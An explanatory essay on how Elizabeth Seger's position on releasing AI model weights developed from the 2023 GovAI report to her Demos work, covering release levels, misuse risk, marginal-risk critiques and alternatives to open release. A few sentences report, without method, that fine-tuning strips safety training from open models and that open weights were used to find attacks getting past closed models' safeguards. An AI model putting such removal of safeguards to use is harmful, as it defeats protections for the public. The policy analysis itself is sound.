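# How Elizabeth Seger's position on AI openness developed from GovAI to Demos

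## What releasing an AI model means, and Seger's first work on the question

Elizabeth Seger trained as a philosopher of science and works on AI policy, mainly on whether developers of powerful AI models should publish them for anyone to download. In 2023, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, she argued in a report she led that some future models may be too dangerous to release this way. From early 2024, at the London think tank Demos, she worked more on how to be open and what the UK could gain from openness. Her focus changed more than her position, since she already held in her 2023 work that open release does good in most cases.

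### Weights, code and data

The dispute concerns foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data and on which others can build many applications. How such a model turns an input (such as a typed question) into an output (such as an answer or a picture) depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers produced by training. The numbers do nothing by themselves. On a Carnegie Council podcast in March 2024, Seger compared them to an .mp3 file, which is a meaningless string when opened on its own and needs a player to turn it into music. A model's equivalent of the player is mainly the inference code, the software that runs the weights on a new input.

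A developer also has the training code that produced the weights, the training data, and any documentation it kept of how and why it built the model. It can publish any one of these and keep the rest private. Ordinary software is simpler because there is only the source code, which is either public or not. In a July 2024 interview, Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, Seger pointed out that even "the code" of an AI model splits into code for training, inference, fine-tuning and processing data. She said it was still unclear which of these a developer had to publish for the model to count as open source.

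Weights get most of the attention because of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples so that it does one job well. Anyone who has the weights can do this cheaply. Someone with the training code but no weights would have to train the model from scratch, which Seger said would cost billions of dollars for the largest models. On the Carnegie Council podcast, she concluded that most of the harm people fear from a release requires only the weights, while many of the benefits, such as understanding how a model was made or reproducing it, also require the code and records. A developer who releases little besides the weights therefore creates most of the risk and only part of the benefit. However, a small firm that wants to adapt a large model to its own trade also needs little more than the weights and the code to run them, and Seger counted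 this among the benefits of Meta's releases.

A model is not open source just because anyone can download its weights. The term comes from software, where the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, maintains the definition. The source code must be public, and its licence must let people build on it, share it and sell what they make, without discriminating against any group of people or field of use. Anyone could download the weights of Llama 2, the language model that Meta published in 2023, but Meta's licence restricted how they could use them. Llama 2 is therefore "open-weight" rather than open source. Seger told Wallach, the podcast's host, that people who say "open-source AI" very often mean only that somebody has shared the weights.

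People still use the term "open source" loosely for AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), a paper on strategy for middle-sized countries, defines open-source AI as open-weight models. By contrast, Anastasia Stasenko, who founded the AI company Pleias, holds in *The Commons we have not (yet) created* (2026) that open-source AI does not exist in the sense that open-source software does.

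### From fully closed to fully open

A developer also has to choose how much access to give, and to whom. Seger relied on the account by Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (The Carnegie Council transcript prints the name as "Irene Sullivan".) In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) looked at how developers had released their systems between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the options in six levels.

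| Level | What people outside the developer get | Examples in Solaiman |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with chosen samples | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A simple interface to a model on the developer's own servers | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | A programming interface, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 at first release |
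| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, training data included | EleutherAI's GPT-J, BigScience's BLOOM |

An API, or application programming interface, lets other people's software send requests to the model while the weights stay with the developer. Solaiman regarded this level as well suited to structured access, in which outsiders use or study a model through an interface that the developer controls. The developer can see who is using the model and how, limit how often they use it and cut them off. The developer loses these controls once somebody else has downloaded the weights, and that person can also remove safety filters. Outside researchers can examine a downloadable model far more thoroughly, though, and this trade-off between auditing and control applies at each step towards full openness.

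Developers can also vet people before giving them access to a model, whether it is hosted, offered through an API or downloadable. Solaiman thought vetting was unreliable for downloadable models, because researchers share them with colleagues and the developer cannot monitor every copy. But vetting still makes access harder, and Solaiman did not dismiss it.

Staged release differs from the other levels on the scale because it is a timetable, and a model released this way can end up at one of those other levels. In 2019, OpenAI released four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months, from smallest to largest, while it and outside partners studied the possible harms. Solaiman notes that the model would now count as downloadable. In the history she assembled, developers increasingly closed or limited access to their language models after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters (roughly, weights)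 tended to stay near the open end, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. The fully open systems came mostly from groups founded with the aim of being open.

In 2023 Solaiman found no standard for responsible release and no body with the job of writing one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight practice across several jurisdictions, still found no commonly adopted standard for when or how a developer should release an advanced model openly.

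### How release became a public dispute

Until 2022, this was largely an argument among researchers. Then Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The company planned to release a hosted version first and the weights later, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the hosted release, according to Solaiman. Stability AI later let anyone download the model, subject to terms of use, and alter it on their own machine. People could use it to make art, or to make fake and damaging pictures of real people.

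Meta's turn came in early 2023. The company offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers whom it had approved, and within days they were circulating online, which is the weakness of gated downloads that Solaiman had just described. In July Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for general download, and so one of the largest technology companies became the chief advocate of openness. Protesters gathered outside Meta to object. (Seger's own summary of these events, in a November 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, puts the leak after Llama 2, but it was the first model that leaked.)

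Meanwhile the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and some parties to the talks wanted to exempt developers of open-source models from regulation. Such an exemption would make the vague vocabulary a legal problem, because it would be unclear whether a model with public weights but a restrictive licence qualified. On AXRP, Seger described a debate that was polarising quickly, with one side unwilling to hear about dangers and the other unwilling to hear about benefits.

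### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Seger began in bioethics and finished her Cambridge doctorate in 2022. Its subject was trust in AI for health care, according to *Elizabeth Seger*, a profile by the Tony Blair Institute, her present employer. At GovAI she led research on how developers share foundation models and on "AI democratisation", a phrase then common in company announcements. The phrase irritated her because, she told AXRP's host Daniel Filan, companies would open-source a model and declare it democratised, and she could not tell what that meant.

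In March 2023, Seger, Aviv Ovadya, Ben Garfinkel, Divya Siddarth and Allan Dafoe published *Democratising AI: Multiple Meanings, Goals, and Methods*, an eight-page paper. They sorted what people meant by "democratising AI" into four categories.

Democratising *use* means letting more people benefit from the technology by lowering costs, simplifying interfaces or helping them adapt a model to a particular job. Microsoft's promise to put AI into every application is an example.

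Democratising *development* means letting more people take part in designing and building AI. Publishing a model does this, as do training for would-be developers, access to computing power, and no-code tools that let people who cannot program make their own models.

Democratising *profits* means spreading the money that AI companies make. Governments could tax and redistribute it, or companies could sign a windfall clause, an advance promise to share any profits large enough to be measured as a percentage of world output. Seger called this category "benefits" in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?*, a GovAI post whose first version preceded the paper. She and her co-authors narrowed it to profits because wider use and wider development also spread benefits, so the broader category counted those benefits twice.

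Democratising *governance* means giving more people influence over who may use AI and for what, how developers build it, and whether they release it.

Open release has only a small place in this scheme. Seger said on AXRP that open-sourcing is one form of model-sharing, model-sharing is one way to democratise development, and development is one of the four things that people want to democratise. People who want to spread profits or power more widely have other tools, some of them more direct. Seger did not deny that progress in one category can help another. When more people can build products, more people earn from them and the large laboratories face more competition. The public learned enough about AI from ChatGPT, a closed model with an easy interface, to hold opinions on how to regulate it.

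Governance is about how people reach decisions, whereas the other three are mostly about access. Seger's example in the GovAI post is Stable Diffusion. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, defended its release as an alternative to leaving powerful technology with a "centralized, unelected entity". The release made development more democratic but arguably not governance, because a single company had decided for everyone that a technology with both harmful and beneficial uses should be free to all.

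The two can conflict. Suppose that a fair and well-informed public process concludes that a model is too risky to publish. The decision is democratic, but it shuts out people who would have built on the model. Seger saw no paradox in this, since democracies restrict access all the time, with speed limits, gun laws and controls on medicines. The example is hypothetical and doesn't tell us how any public would decide, but it shows that an appeal to democracy cannot by itself settle whether to release a model. Advocates of openness who make that appeal have to accept that the public may decide against release.

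Filan pressed her with objections from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whose *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) the paper cites. Himmelreich argues that AI is the wrong thing to democratise. If the police misuse facial recognition, they should answer for it, and they already answer to democratic institutions. More layers of participation are expensive, demand knowledge that most people lack, and may conflict with existing institutions. Seger conceded most of this. Part of the disagreement is about words, because she counts deciding how the police may use AI as AI governance. She also accepted that democratic governance is not good in itself, and that the effort put into it should depend on the stakes. A public panel could usefully discuss how much risk is acceptable, but hardly how to measure a model's capabilities, which even experts find difficult.

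Himmelreich's objection is strongest where an identifiable institution uses the AI. It has less force against the release of weights, because anybody can then use the model, and no police force or ministry decides how it is used on the people it might hurt. If the public is to have a say, it must have it before the weights are published.

The work is least developed on how the public would have a say in release decisions. The GovAI post mentions citizens' assemblies and online deliberation but leaves their design for later. On AXRP, Seger said this was where her expertise ended, and referred listeners to Ovadya and to the Collective Intelligence Project, which Siddarth runs with Saffron Huang. She did not think every decision needed a special forum; regulation by an elected government would also count. The paper relies mainly on governance to resolve conflicts between the other aims, but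 does not specify which process should resolve the conflict over release.

In February 2024, by then a director at Demos, Seger set out the same four meanings in an article for the Carnegie Council, *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?* (Seger, 2024). On the Council's podcast a month later, she called governance the most important of the four. She told Filan that the much longer GovAI report of 2023 rests on an idea similar to the one behind the four meanings. It involves asking what people hope to get from open-sourcing a model and then, where the risks are high, looking for other ways to get it.

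## The 2023 GovAI report and its case for withholding some models

In September 2023, GovAI published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues. They argued that for some highly capable models likely to appear in the near future, the risks of open-sourcing may outweigh the benefits, and that if so, developers should not open-source those models, "at least not initially". They did not claim that any existing model was too risky to publish. They thought that open-sourcing had so far substantially benefited most software and AI development, and that a model withheld at first might become safe to release once society had better defences. They called a model "open-source" if anyone could download at least its weights and architecture (the code that specifies its structure) free of charge. They left licence terms out of this definition because a licence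 will not deter someone planning serious harm.

More than twenty people signed the report, and a note on its first page says that not all of them endorse every claim. Seger told Filan on AXRP that she did not endorse every claim either, so that interview is the better guide to her own views. They recorded it shortly before the British government's AI summit of November 2023 and published it on 26 November. In it, she called open-sourcing "overwhelmingly good" and said the report favoured it in the vast majority of cases.

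### Which models the authors had in mind

Seger and colleagues defined a highly capable foundation model as one that performs well across a broad range of intellectual tasks, often as well as a person or better. They worried that such a model might make extreme harm possible, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. Their examples were help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and very persuasive propaganda. They avoided the usual phrase "frontier model" because the frontier moves, and a dangerous model is still dangerous after better ones appear.

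Seger said on AXRP that she did not think any existing system could do this kind of harm. She thought it wise to assume that such systems would exist in the not too distant future, because early signs of the abilities were already visible. The report is less consistent on timing. Its main text calls it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could pose extreme risks, but a footnote declines to predict how risky that generation will be. This can be read as a precaution rather than a forecast, but it leaves "the near future" vague. The most specific estimate came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. After tests with biosecurity experts, it had reported that language models without safeguards could help a bad actor more than the internet alone. It thought the effect was probably small at the time but could become serious in two to three years.

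Filan asked whether a model too dangerous to publish might also be too dangerous to build. Seger thought this was a fair argument but considered a coordinated halt unlikely, so the report addresses a situation in which companies keep building. In that situation, she said, it is easier to keep people safe if the most dangerous models do not spread widely. She personally worried that AI might threaten human survival, but she wanted the report to reach readers who did not share that worry.

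### Misuse and inherited flaws

People who have a model's weights can remove its safety filters and, with more skill and effort, fine-tune it to restore abilities that the developer trained out or to add new ones. When customers fine-tune a model through an API, the developer can at least inspect the examples they use. The notes to the Center for Humane Technology's *The Promise and Peril of Open Source AI* (2023), a podcast episode with Seger and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, describe a paper in which Ladish and his co-authors undid the safety training of one version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities. Publishing one model can also expose others to attack. Researchers had used the weights of open models to find attacks that got past the safeguards of the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

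Many more people can afford to run a large model than to train one. Seger and colleagues estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while running it cost between 0.2 and 6 cents for a 750-word prompt. Some kinds of misuse might need only a few prompts, such as looking for a single security flaw in the software that runs a power grid.

The other danger is accidental harm. Developers build products on foundation models, so a bias or security hole in the original can pass into all of those products. They also fine-tune the model, combine it with other tools and put it to untested uses, which can undo earlier fixes or create new faults. Licences matter here, as Seger pointed out on Hear This Idea in 2024. Someone bent on harm ignores the licence, but an open-source licence lets law-abiding firms build the same flawed model into many products.

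A developer can correct a model available through an API once for everybody, but each user of a published model has to install the correction. Users of ordinary open-source software usually don't install such fixes, and Seger and colleagues expected people to be even slower to update AI models. An update to ordinary software usually makes the program work better, whereas a safety update to a model often makes it do less, so someone who uses an image generator to make nude art has a reason to keep the old version. This was a guess about incentives, and Seger told Filan that she did not know whether people really were slower to update AI models.

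### Why openness may help attackers more than defenders

Advocates of open source have a good reply from the history of software. Publishing code lets attackers look for holes, but it also lets many more people find and mend them, and the defenders often gain more. Seger and colleagues accepted this for software. For AI they used a 2020 analysis by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe of the offence-defence balance, which here means whether publishing something useful to both sides does more for those who would cause harm or for those who would prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe considered five factors:

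- whether each side could have obtained the knowledge anyway
- whether it can understand and apply the knowledge
- how many more people will work on defences after publication
- whether effective fixes exist
- how hard it is to get the fixes to everyone who needs them

Attackers can often find the holes in ordinary software by themselves, so publication gives them little. A patch is relatively easy to write, usually closes the hole completely and reaches users through automatic updates. Faults in a large AI model are also easy to find, but even the developer may not know what causes them, because the inner workings of these models are poorly understood. It may be impossible to remove every bias a model has learned from its training data. Some misuse calls for changes in society as well as in the model. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Seger gave the example of alignment, the problem of getting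 AI systems to act as people intend, which she said no individual coder is going to fix with a patch. The report calls its conclusion tentative and says the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders is likely to vary with the model, its use and the components released.

Filan applied the argument to KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go. Some of his colleagues had found odd ways of playing that confuse it. The developers were trying to fix the weakness, and his colleagues were checking whether the fixes worked and publishing the results. Seger agreed that this was a huge benefit of open development. But the colleagues had found the weakness by playing against the program. They did not strictly need its weights, although having it on their own computers made the work much easier. An API therefore protects a model less than one might suppose, and outsiders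 can do useful safety research without the weights.

He then raised a harder objection, that the argument about patches concerns faults inside the model, whereas the harm happens outside it. If one person uses an open model to make a pathogen, others might use the same model to develop a drug against it. Seger was wary of an arms race, preferred preventing misuse to building "a bigger stick", and admitted that she was not answering very well. The report covers this only briefly, describing AI-based defences as underdeveloped and hard to deploy across a whole society. This leaves a gap in its case, because a model that is very hard to repair can still help defenders more than attackers once it is public. The balance may differ between, say, computer security and biology.

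### Other ways to get the benefits

Seger said that most of the report is about the benefits of open release. She and her colleagues considered three: evaluation by outsiders, faster progress, and wider control over AI. For each, they asked how much open release contributes when the model is highly capable, and what else could provide the same benefit.

Open release lets anybody look for faults. A developer that withholds a model can still pay the public to report simple bugs. OpenAI tried a similar scheme for safety problems in ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions for a total of $20,000 in prizes, though they seemed to add little to what its own testers had found. Deeper problems need testers who can fine-tune the model, because some behaviours appear only after somebody has modified it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* proposed giving vetted auditors the weights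 through a gated download, or building a "research API" that gives them more freedom than an ordinary one. Because developers might choose friendly auditors, it also suggested that governments consider making audits compulsory. Seger thought that, of all the benefits, outside evaluation probably gained the most from open release.

Progress can mean new applications, more capable models or better safety research. New applications gain most from openness because anyone can adapt the model, and the authors suggested plug-ins that the developer reviews, or gated downloads for identified firms. More capable models depend on money, data and computing power that few outsiders have. (By early 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary*, DeepSeek had announced an open-weight model comparable to a closed one from OpenAI at software engineering, but DeepSeek is itself a well-funded company.)

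Safety researchers who test a model's answers can often work through an API, but interpretability researchers, who study its inner workings, need almost full access. Seger argued that this did not justify publishing the largest models, since interpretability researchers were still struggling with small ones. Filan partly disagreed, saying that some of the interesting questions are about what changes as models grow, and that researchers clearly value having the weights. The report conceded that suitable research APIs did not yet fully exist.

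Of Seger's four meanings of democratisation, open release helps most with development and least with governance. It can also strengthen the company that publishes the model, which can put outsiders' improvements into its own products and hire people who already know its tools. The report's alternatives give the public a direct say in decisions. They include citizens' assemblies, government regulation, democratically selected oversight boards, and a special share through which a public trust could outvote all other shareholders.

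These measures replace only part of what openness provides. An assembly gives people a collective say over what a model may do, whereas anyone who has the weights can decide that for themselves. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count this freedom among the main benefits of open models. An ordinary API requires users to send their data to the developer, whereas an open model, they add, lets users in health care or finance keep confidential data on their own machines.

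Filan asked how much of the benefit the substitutes could deliver. Seger guessed "quite a bit", and for safety research probably the vast majority, but neither she nor the report had measured it. She said open release is the easy option because it brings all the benefits at once, while the alternatives need more money, organisation and cooperation. She thought they were worthwhile when the risks were severe enough. The danger is that a company withholds its weights and nobody then pays for the alternatives. Withholding costs the company little and may suit it commercially. The report warns that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage.

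### Staged release as an example

Unlike the other substitutes, staged release can end in open release, as it did with GPT-2. In the report's version, the developer keeps each size of the model behind an API, watches how people try to abuse it, and makes corrections before offering a larger one. Seger said the developer could publish the model after months without worrying new abilities, if it had not needed to add many restrictions. If the developer has to add safeguards at every stage to prevent dangerous uses, the model is not ready, because users could remove those safeguards as soon as they had the weights.

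The process delays the benefits, and competitors who skip it may take the developer's customers. It also teaches the developer more about abuse of the existing model than about what others could turn it into, because people who use a model through an API usually cannot alter it as freely as people who have the weights. The report therefore recommends that expert testers also fine-tune the model before release. Seger accepted that even a careful trial cannot show what people will do with the weights ten years later, and the decision to publish them is irreversible.

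Filan asked why the report looked for alternatives to open release instead of ways to make it safer. Seger replied that making it safer was the harder technical problem. A developer might train a model to put a hidden mark in every picture it makes, or rely on chips that won't run an altered model. But these protections would have to keep working even though users could change the code and weights. She did not think this impossible, and said it would be great if somebody managed it.

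### Recommendations

Seger and colleagues advised developers to work out why they want to publish a model, assess the risks, and check whether another method would achieve the same goal more safely. A developer that intends to publish should test more thoroughly than one that does not, and its tests should cover what others could do by altering the model. If others could easily remove a safeguard, it is better for the model never to have the dangerous ability. Users easily disabled the safety filter in the first version of Stable Diffusion, so for later versions Stability AI removed unsuitable material from the training data instead.

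The report recommended that standards bodies, developers and open-source communities agree on which components a developer can safely publish, and in which combinations. Nobody had yet worked out in detail what each combination lets people do. The report favored fine-grained standards partly to protect openness, since a crude rule would also block harmless releases.

"Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models" recommended that governments oversee open models and enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough, because developers might not adopt them voluntarily. The options included liability for foreseeable harm, compulsory risk assessments, licensing and fines. Liability is more flexible, but it applies only after the damage, and causation is hard to prove when a criminal has misused the model. Regulation can act before release, but complying with it costs more, and the industry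 may gain too much influence over the regulator. The report did not recommend a particular mix or set a threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous. It summarised its approach as "make open-source decisions with care", which is much milder than a ban on open models.

### The marginal-risk objection

Critics thought that even this overstated the dangers. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a brief that Stanford University issued in December, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argued that policy should depend on marginal risk, the harm that open models add beyond what people can already do with closed models or older technology such as search engines. They found little rigorous evidence of this added harm.

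Some studies had warned that language models give out dangerous information about biological weapons, without mentioning that the same information was on Wikipedia. An attacker would still need a laboratory and considerable skill. In disinformation campaigns, spreading the material is harder than writing it. Models that help attackers find security holes also help defenders, and Google had shown that such models greatly improved the detection of holes in open-source software.

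Sexual imagery was the exception, because open image models had made it much easier to produce fake intimate pictures of real people and images of child sexual abuse, while closed models had relatively effective safeguards against this. But image models take far less computing power to train than large language models, so licensing only the models that need the most computing power would miss them. The GovAI report mentions such images as a present harm, but its main argument is about much more capable models.

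*Propaganda or Science*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, used the GovAI report as a test case for the evidence that open language models would help bioterrorists. It also complained about policy papers that recommend "other means" which would do only a hundredth of the good. One reader replied that existing models did not seem very helpful to bioterrorists and agreed that the studies lacked the necessary controlled experiments. But the reader thought the essay exaggerated in places and understated the case for risk.

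The report's thesis is about future models, so poor evidence about existing ones does not refute it. Seger and colleagues did consider what an attacker could have obtained anyway, which is the first factor in Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis. But they applied it mainly to knowledge of a model's faults and said much less about knowledge of weapons, which the worst cases involve. Their best evidence about weapons was Anthropic's comparison with the internet, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

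Kapoor and colleagues turned the objection into a six-step procedure in February 2024. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting convened by Mozilla and Columbia University, lists the steps. An assessor specifies the threat, examines the risk and the defences that exist without open models, presents evidence of how much risk publishing the weights would add, judges how hard it would be to defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. The procedure is compatible with the GovAI report's call for rigorous risk assessment. Two of Kapoor's co-authors, Peter Cihon and Stella Biderman, had given feedback on that report.

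The remaining disagreement is about what to do while the evidence is poor. Bommasani and colleagues feared that licensing and liability would hurt open developers most, because these developers often have less money and cannot control what others do with their models. They preferred to act closer to the harm, for example by screening people who order biological sequences. Seger and colleagues gave more weight to the fact that nobody can recall published weights if proof of harm arrives later, which Kapoor and colleagues also accept. But a developer that waits for proof of safety may withhold a useful model because of a danger that never appears. Seger told Filan that in every group she had joined, people from both camps could agree that a model too dangerous to open-source might one day exist, but they had not agreed on how to recognise one.

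## 2024: from whether to release a model to how to be open

By March 2024, when Seger appeared on the Carnegie Council podcast, she was directing digital policy research at Demos. She argued that people were posing the release question badly, as a set of either-or choices. They spoke as if a model had to be fully closed or fully open, which ignores the levels of access in between on Solaiman's scale. They also spoke as if one answer had to cover all AI models, although people who worry about release usually mean only the most advanced ones. And they treated the decision as permanent, when a developer can keep a model closed at first, study how people use it, and publish it later. (Closing a published model is much harder, so this is also an argument for starting closed when in doubt.)

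The 2023 report had made all of these points, but Seger sounded less sure about leaving dangerous models with a few companies. The best argument she had heard for it was that three or four companies are easier to identify and regulate, and she did not know whether she accepted it. A few months earlier, she had made a similar argument to Filan as her own view. She now stressed that control could fail in two ways. A handful of firms could dominate a lucrative technology, or the wrong people could get hold of it.

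### Safety tests and what should follow them

The EU's AI Act and a US executive order had both singled out large models by the computation used to train them, with thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations respectively. Seger supported such thresholds as triggers for safety tests. She called computation a "terrible proxy" for what a model can do, but it gave regulators a clear cut-off when they did not know which capabilities to look for. She also thought the thresholds would restrain the largest companies, which could afford the tests, and give smaller developers below them a chance to catch up.

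Her own remarks on Hear This Idea that July show how the proxy can fail. She said open-source developers were especially good at reproducing the abilities of a very large model in a much smaller one, for example by fine-tuning the small model on the large one's answers. The smaller model may match the larger one only in a narrow field, but if that field is dangerous, a size threshold will miss it.

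The larger gap was in how a model could be shared after testing. As Seger described the rules on the Carnegie Council podcast, a developer above the threshold had to look for dangerous capabilities, but no rule governed how it could share a model that had them. It could still publish the weights, at some risk to its reputation. She understood why legislators had stopped there, since nobody knew enough to write the next rule. She expected progress within a year and mentioned work by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. Developers would also benefit from such a rule, because they would know in advance which standards they had to meet.

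Nearly two years later, *Beyond the Binary* set out tiers of release. How openly a developer may publish would depend on the safety it has demonstrated and the risks of the context. The tiers were a proposal for the kind of rule Seger had found missing.

### Different kinds of openness for different people

Seger had observed that many harms require only a model's weights, while many benefits require much more. This was a reason to stop judging openness by the weights alone, and others were reaching the same conclusion. On 29 February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics convened more than 40 people from open-source AI companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society. Mozilla's *Readouts from the Columbia Convening on openness and AI* says their task was to work out what "open" should mean for AI. They produced a technical memorandum with three approaches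 to openness. The framework paper that followed in May, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, looked at what each component of a system contributes.

Mozilla's *Policy Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* reports that participants wanted openness to extend beyond models to data, hardware and user interfaces. Developers among them asked for clearer guidance on how to apply this principle. Most participants already worked on open AI, so we cannot infer much from their agreement about the views of people who feared it.

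On Hear This Idea, Seger adopted the convening's broader term, "AI openness", and distinguished it from "open-source AI", which the Open Source Initiative was still working to define. AI openness covers which components a developer publishes, how well it documents them, how it releases the model, and what the licence allows. Some people use "openness" to mean that they can see how a system works and others to mean that they have permission to use it, and a developer can provide either without the other.

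What people need depends on what they are doing. A researcher may need to download the model but care little about the licence's commercial terms, which matter a great deal to a company building a product. Someone who just wants to ask a chatbot questions needs a good interface and has no use for the weights. Civil-society groups mostly want to know how a company tests its systems. One of the hosts said that the most accessible models for ordinary people were therefore the closed ones, and Seger agreed.

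*Beyond Release* (2025) develops this point by separating the release of a model from people's practical ability to use it. It considers whether they have the necessary resources (such as computers powerful enough to run the weights) and technical skill, and whether the model is useful for their purpose. A comparison of two open-weight and two closed language models found that similar considerations applied to all four.

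Seger hoped that a clear account of who needs access to which parts of a model would allow narrower restrictions. If one component of one model were dangerous in certain hands, a government could restrict that component and leave the rest alone. She had only a rough version of this account and recommended it to listeners as a research project. The approach should work well for chatbot users and for groups that monitor companies, since neither needs the weights. It helps less with researchers who study a model's inner workings. They need the same weights that an attacker would want, so the developer still has to decide whom to trust with them.

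### Release as one defence among several

The 2023 report relied heavily on the point that nobody can recall published weights. On Hear This Idea, Seger said that people often overstate this. People who have already downloaded a model keep their copies, but Hugging Face and GitHub, two of the main sites for sharing models and code, can remove it. Most people will then struggle to find it, which would stop many of those who want to make nude pictures of somebody or harass a politician.

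It would not stop a determined person with the right contacts. Seger accepted that this mattered for the most extreme risks, such as new pathogens, and these risks were the report's main concern. Her qualification therefore applies mostly to harms that are common because they are easy to cause.

She also thought it prudent to expect leaks. One of the hosts pointed out that the weights of even the most powerful models would fit on a small memory card. If a company guards them badly, keeping them private does little to stop a hostile state or a well-funded terrorist group. Seger agreed that withholding a model mainly limits what the general public can do with it. Withholding therefore works best against people who intend extreme harm but cannot steal the weights or find a stolen copy. There may be many such people, but the argument for withholding a model depends partly on how well its developer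 protects it.

Even if developers followed a release rule perfectly, a model might pass every test and turn out to have a dangerous ability after publication. Seger wanted defences at other points too. For example, governments could restrict access to machines that synthesise DNA to prevent biological attacks, which she thought might be easier than controlling models. Bommasani and colleagues had preferred such controls to licensing open models, but Seger wanted them alongside release standards.

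The hosts asked whether a company that found dangerous capabilities in its model could add safeguards that would make it safe to publish. Seger said this was not possible at present, though the company could vet the people who download the model and perhaps alter each copy slightly to trace leaks. Researchers had discussed weights that stop working when somebody tampers with them, but these would also prevent the fine-tuning that makes open models so useful. The problem was still unsolved in March 2026, when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) appeared. Its co-authors included Seger and Bommasani, who had led the Stanford brief on marginal risk.

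Part of Seger's answer was that developers should be more open about their work, for example by publishing more about their data, their safety tests, and how they decide what to build and release. Outsiders could then check whether a company was cutting corners, and whether a model it called dangerous really was. Openness also meant paying for the upkeep of open-source projects that many people depend on, some of them maintained by a single volunteer. These measures would improve decisions about models and help people find faults, but they wouldn't prevent misuse of weights that were already public.

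Seger kept her central claim from 2023, that open release does more good than harm in the vast majority of cases but that a model unfit for public download is conceivable. She had told Filan that nearly everyone she met accepted this much. She now allowed that such a model might be very far off, whereas the 2023 report had expected such models in the near future. She declined to give a date, so she may have been stating common ground rather than making a new forecast.

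The mood of the debate had changed more than Seger's claim. In late 2023 she had described a debate that was polarising fast. By July 2024, she said, people at meetings were annoyed if anybody still called it polarised. That month she was one of many co-authors of a paper from the Carnegie Endowment (not the Carnegie Council). *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024) reported that the conflict between "pro-open" and "anti-open" camps was receding. Seger and her co-authors had come together to look for common ground, so they were more likely than most to find it.

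### *Open Horizons*

In *Open Horizons*, a 2024 report published with Mozilla, Demos explored how to be open with AI models. The report draws on a workshop that experts held that June. It begins with the thirty-year tradition of open-source software, in which programmers improve one another's work by reviewing it, and with the worry that some AI models are too risky to release this openly. It then sets out where people were starting to agree, where they still disagreed, and which questions remained unanswered.

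*Open Horizons* considers what evidence developers should collect when deciding whether to release a model, and how to reduce the risks where they exist, rather than weighing the risks of openness against its benefits. Seger had explained on Hear This Idea that the advantage of this approach is that people who cannot agree on a danger threshold may still agree on what would count as evidence. The first step is a threat model, a clear account of who might cause which harm and by what steps. Writing down the steps also helps show which of them a new model would make easier, which is what the advocates of marginal risk had asked for. Even if people agree on the evidence, though, they can still differ over how much risk to accept.

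Much of the technical part is about how outsiders can properly examine models that stay closed. OpenMined's *Open Horizons*, a blog post with the same title as the report, describes several of the report's examples. OpenMined is a non-profit that makes software for studying data and AI systems without handing them over. Outside auditors had used its software, PySyft, to examine the live systems that choose what users see on LinkedIn and Dailymotion. OpenMined was also working with Reddit on a programme to give researchers access while protecting users' privacy. One of its employees, Dave Buckley, took part in the June workshop, which helps explain its enthusiasm for the report. The audits show that companies can let outsiders examine a working system, but they covered recommender systems rather than large language models, and interpretability research may need far deeper access.

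One of the proposals uses secure enclaves, sealed-off parts of a computer's hardware that run a program without exposing its contents, even to the machine's owner. A researcher could work on a closed model inside one without being able to copy it, so the company would keep its intellectual property. OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* argues that enclaves could also let a group representing the people affected decide how a model is used. Otherwise, the public has to trust a closed model's developer to make that decision, or trust everyone who downloads an open model. This would give Seger's idea of democratic governance a technical form, but people would still have to decide who belongs in the group, and an enclave offers no protection if a copy of the model exists elsewhere.

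Another proposal is to release only some of a model's capabilities openly. With retrieval-augmented generation, a model looks up information in a separate database when it answers, so it doesn't need to hold everything in its weights. A developer could publish the model and give only approved users access to the sensitive databases. Seger had mentioned a similar idea on Hear This Idea, but said she did not know how well it would withstand fine-tuning. This doubt is serious because someone with the weights could train the missing knowledge back in or attach their own database. The method also works better for facts than for skills. A developer can leave out a list of dangerous pathogens more easily than the ability to write harmful code, which is much the same as the ability to write useful code.

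*Open Horizons* argued for more researcher access, which needs less new technology. In October, Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommended that companies run structured access programmes, keep versions of their models stable and clearly labelled, and publish transparency reports. It also recommended that policymakers create a programme with an independent body between companies and researchers, which would make it harder for a company to give access only to friendly researchers.

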